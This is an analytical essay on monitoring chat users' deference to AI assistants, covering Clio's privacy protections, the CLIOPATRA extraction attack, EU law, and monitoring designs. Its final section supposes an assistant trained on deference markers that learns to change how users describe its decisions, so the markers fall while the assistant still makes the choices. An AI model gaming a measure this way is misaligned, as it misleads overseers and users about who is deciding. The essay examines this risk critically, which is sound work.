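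These errors are hard to catch because no one can compare the summaries with the chats. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations, which cover different topics. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had led the model to answer incorrectly.

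In the pilot, the Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. In over half of the conversations, they delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo. A service could publish figures like these every month without identifying any user.

Clio's protections, however, depend partly on company policy. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban or restrict anyone based on Clio's groups alone. But a company that wanted a list of its most deferential users could build one with much the same software.

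### Can outsiders recover private facts?

The main published critique of Clio, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), tests whether an attacker could extract a stranger's secrets by adding conversations to the ones Clio analyses. The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical chats mixed with 1,000 public ones. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker could name the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from those facts alone.

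The attack worked much less often in larger samples. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, it identified the disease of about 2% of targets, but every answer it gave was correct. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain disclosures are a serious breach, and that a system that relies on language models to remove private details can't guarantee that the models will do so.

Anthropic disputes that the attack is practical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to add conversations, and most of the added conversations would never enter the random sample. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that that audit didn't cover this kind of attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design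 in advance.

Anthropic's answer is fairly convincing for an occasional study of a small random sample. It would be much weaker for a permanent monitor that read every conversation, because an attacker wouldn't have to guess when the study would run or depend on their conversations being sampled.

Readers can also infer suppressed results for small groups from the published ones. The appendix gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Clio would suppress the last category, but a reader could work out that one conversation showed high frustration. If the categories were levels of deference and a reader knew who was in the group, the missing 1% could expose someone.

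### Why one person's change requires linked conversations

Sharma and colleagues write that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. A single transcript can show that a user asked Claude to decide something, but not whether she would have decided it herself a year ago.

A service might sample one conversation from each of 1,000 users in January and again in June, and find phrases such as "it told me to" in 100 of the January conversations and 120 of the June ones. Perhaps 20 people have begun to defer, or perhaps 20 people who never talked this way have left and 20 who have always talked this way about bosses and doctors have joined. The service could distinguish these cases only by linking each user's conversations.

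Linking also makes flags more accurate, because the service can ignore people who already talked this way before they used an assistant. But judging by Haber's results, it would need about 150 messages from before a change and 150 from after it. Someone who writes five messages a week would take more than a year to write that many. So the service would have to keep a long record of the conversations people are most likely to want deleted, such as those about a divorce or an illness.

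The company could instead update a score after each conversation and delete the text. This would greatly reduce what a thief could read, but the company would still hold a score for each account that supposedly measured how easily the person let others decide for her. It also could not check a surprising score against the messages that produced it.

Clio's current safeguards assume that nobody links conversations over time. In its appendix, Anthropic gives each study's separate random sample as one reason to think that attackers can't combine several studies. It says it would reconsider this if it ever supported research that followed people over time.

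### What could happen to the records

A company that scored its users' deference by how passively they wrote would partly be ranking them by mental health, even if it didn't mean to. In the research on tweets about the months after childbirth, less agentic language was associated with symptoms of depression, and in the Facebook study, locus of control was closely related to stress.

Advertisers and fraudsters would want a list of people who tend to do what they are told, and a lender might offer those people worse terms. An employer who bought assistant accounts for its staff might read a high deference score as poor judgement, although the employee may have followed the assistant because it was right. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site Netzpolitik, includes a 2026 report that a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record fine over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr. A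 company can promise never to share deference scores, but a new owner, a court order or a breach could still expose them.

Even a wrong score could do damage. A woman in a custody dispute would have trouble explaining why an AI company had recorded that she let a chatbot make her decisions. The calculation above suggests that most such records would be false.

People may also stop writing honestly if they know a program is judging them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users might find even Clio invasive and trust assistants less. Someone worried about her dependence on AI might avoid mentioning it, or ask about her marriage on a service with weaker safeguards. The monitor would then miss her dependence, and she would lose a place to talk about it.

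### What European law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover a deference flag attached to an account. The flag is personal data, and generating it counts as profiling under the regulation, which includes automated analysis of a person's health, behaviour or reliability. Users could ask to see their flags, and the company would probably have to assess the risks before it started flagging accounts.

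The harder legal question is whether the flag counts as health data, which companies may process only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice interprets sensitive data, which includes health data, broadly. In 2022 it held that information is sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it, such as an official's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed. A flag labeled "possible psychological dependence" would very likely count as health data. One labeled "often asks for recommendations" might not, but that would be harder to argue if the company used the flag to find people in distress.

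The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing someone's account because the monitor flagged them could count as one, but having the assistant ask "what do you think yourself?" almost certainly wouldn't.

The EU is revising these rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a negotiating position. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the European Commission has proposed narrowing. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the current rules still apply. Netzpolitik reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights, and that Uber drivers have used the GDPR's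 right of access to defend their employment rights.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under these guidelines, for example, the ban does not cover a system that infers emotion from the text of an article. By the same reasoning, it would not cover a monitor that reads only the words of a chat.

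A monitor that also recorded how people typed could fall under the ban, because keystroke patterns count as biometric data under the guidelines. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used typing and pauses to study reliance on AI. If a university used similar recordings to infer that students felt anxious or helpless without an assistant, it would risk breaking the law. Deference isn't clearly an emotion, but "emotions or intentions" has a broad meaning in the guidelines, and under them companies should not avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

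A text-only monitor isn't automatically legal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR. The GDPR is the more serious obstacle for a chat service.

### The case for monitoring

The people most harmed by unhealthy deference are often the least likely to report it. Cheng and colleagues found that regular users often misjudge what they ask AI for, and people who adopt a false belief seldom know that it is false. A company that waits for complaints will hear mainly from people who have already recognised the problem.

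Some harm also builds up over time. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who acts against her own values ends up in circumstances that reflect those choices, and may not notice for years. A woman who lets an assistant choose her job, then her city, then whom to see there can't get those years back once she realises she wanted something else. An early question about what she wanted might have been enough to prevent this.

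Ordinary business measures would also push companies toward more disempowering assistants, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations with high disempowerment potential. A company that measured only satisfaction and frequency of use could make its assistant steadily more disempowering while both improved. It needs some measure of dependence to weigh against them.

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If one in 1,000 of them deferred unhealthily, that would be more than 800,000 people. Companies already scan chats for spam, fraud and other abuse, so refusing to look for dependence would give users little extra privacy and would leave out a check meant to protect the users themselves.

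Screening can be worthwhile even when its positive predictive value is low. Most women whom doctors recall after a mammogram turn out not to have breast cancer, but the screening can still be useful because a further test shows which of them do. If the service responded to each of its 10,890 flags with a ten-second question about the user's own view, the questions would take users about 30 hours in total. If they helped only one in ten of the true cases, 90 people would benefit.

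This argument makes ignoring the problem hard to defend. But much of it supports measuring dependence across the whole population, and the mammogram comparison depends on a reliable follow-up test, which doesn't yet exist for deference. The ten-second question also works without a stored flag, since an assistant could ask it whenever a user requested a verdict on her life and then discard the answer.

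### Less intrusive designs

The alternatives differ mainly in who can see a person's conversations linked over time.

| Design | Who sees the linked conversations | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer panel | Researchers whom the volunteers have authorised | Whether individuals change, and whether markers detect it |
| Analysis on the user's device | The user | Whether her own wording or requests have changed |
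| Differentially private statistics | Nobody outside the company | Trends across all users |

A panel consists of people who agree to let researchers study their chats and send them questionnaires. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab's 2025 study of emotional use of ChatGPT is a useful model. The researchers ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. In a separate four-week experiment, nearly 1,000 volunteers used ChatGPT under different conditions and reported on their well-being. Very heavy users tended to report more dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

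A panel on deference could collect data that study lacked, such as people's decisions before and after they receive advice. Anthropic already has part of this arrangement in place. It says it may combine people's interview answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and may compare the answers of anyone who takes part more than once.

Rare problems are hard to study with a panel. If one person in 1,000 defers unhealthily, a random panel of 4,000 would include about four such people. Measuring a marker's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 of them, so the panel would need 92,000 members. If the problem affected one in 50 of the heaviest users, a panel of 4,600 of those users would be enough. Volunteers may also be unusually reflective, and people ashamed of their chats may refuse to join.

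On-device analysis avoids most of the privacy harms. A program on the user's phone could compare her recent messages with older ones and tell her, for example, that she asked the assistant to make 40 decisions this month, up from 12 in March. She would know whether those were restaurant choices or a role-play, so a false alarm would do her little harm. Only she can say whether she endorses the change on reflection. A similar analysis led some of Cheng and colleagues' participants to plan to ask for fewer verdicts.

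Intentions may not last, though, and the people who most need such a summary may never open it. A controlling partner with access to the phone could read it. The public would learn nothing from it unless users shared their results, and the company would usually still hold the chats on its servers.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what published statistics can reveal. The publisher adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Formally, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*, a method *M* must satisfy:

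Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) in *E*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with a person's record included as without it.

Suppose the service publishes the number of users it flags. Each person can change the total by at most one, so at ε = 0.5 a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3, which is negligible next to 10,890 flags. If the service instead published the number of flagged conversations, and one user could contribute 300, hiding her entire contribution would require noise with a standard deviation of about 850. Counting each person once avoids this, but the service then has to link each user's conversations internally.

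Text is harder to keep private than a count. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research, describes a differentially private alternative to Clio. The system adds noise when grouping conversations and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. Unlike Clio's privacy protections, Urania's guarantee doesn't depend on a language model successfully removing names.

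The differential privacy guarantee covers one conversation, not a user's whole history, so someone who discussed the same divorce in 50 chats would get much weaker protection. It also doesn't restrict what the company can read. Summarising a conversation as keywords discards the grammar that a deference monitor needs, since "job", "advice" and "resign" could summarise both "I decided to resign" and "it told me to resign". A service would do better to classify each conversation for deference, then publish only noisy counts.

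### Training assistants to reduce the markers

A company that measured deference through users' wording would be tempted to train its assistant to lower the measured rate. Developers often train models by rewarding the responses that score best on some measure. If the reward depended on users writing "I decided" and avoiding "I'll do what you say", the assistant might learn to leave decisions to users, but it might equally learn to make the same recommendations in a way that changed how users described their decisions.

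For example, a user asks whether to leave her job. The original assistant tells her to resign, and she replies, "OK, I'll do what you say." The retrained assistant says she already seems to know the job is wrong for her and asks what she has decided. She replies, "I've decided to resign." The assistant has made the decision in both cases, but the second conversation contains no marker of deference, and she may sincerely believe that the choice was hers.

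The company's figures could then improve dramatically without much benefit to anyone. Suppose 1,000 users defer unhealthily before the training and the monitor flags 900 of them. After the training, 950 users still defer unhealthily, but the monitor flags only 300. Flags have fallen by two thirds and unhealthy deference by only 5%, because the monitor's sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 32%. A validation study done before the training would not reveal this, since it tested the marker on conversations with the earlier assistant.

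To find out what had changed, the company would need a measure not used in the training. It could ask panel members to make low-stakes choices, randomly vary which option the assistant recommends, and count how many people follow the recommendation. If just as many followed it after the training as before, only their wording would have changed. The company would have to keep these results out of later training too, or the assistant might learn to behave differently in the test.

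Rewarding the assistant's own conduct would be safer than rewarding users' words. Developers could train it to ask for the user's view before giving its own, and to explain what would count against its recommendation. Even then, they would have to distinguish unhealthy deference from ordinary deference. If an assistant tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance and he answers "OK, I'll do what you say", a monitor might count his reply as a failure, and an assistant trained to avoid such replies might ask for his view before telling him to call.
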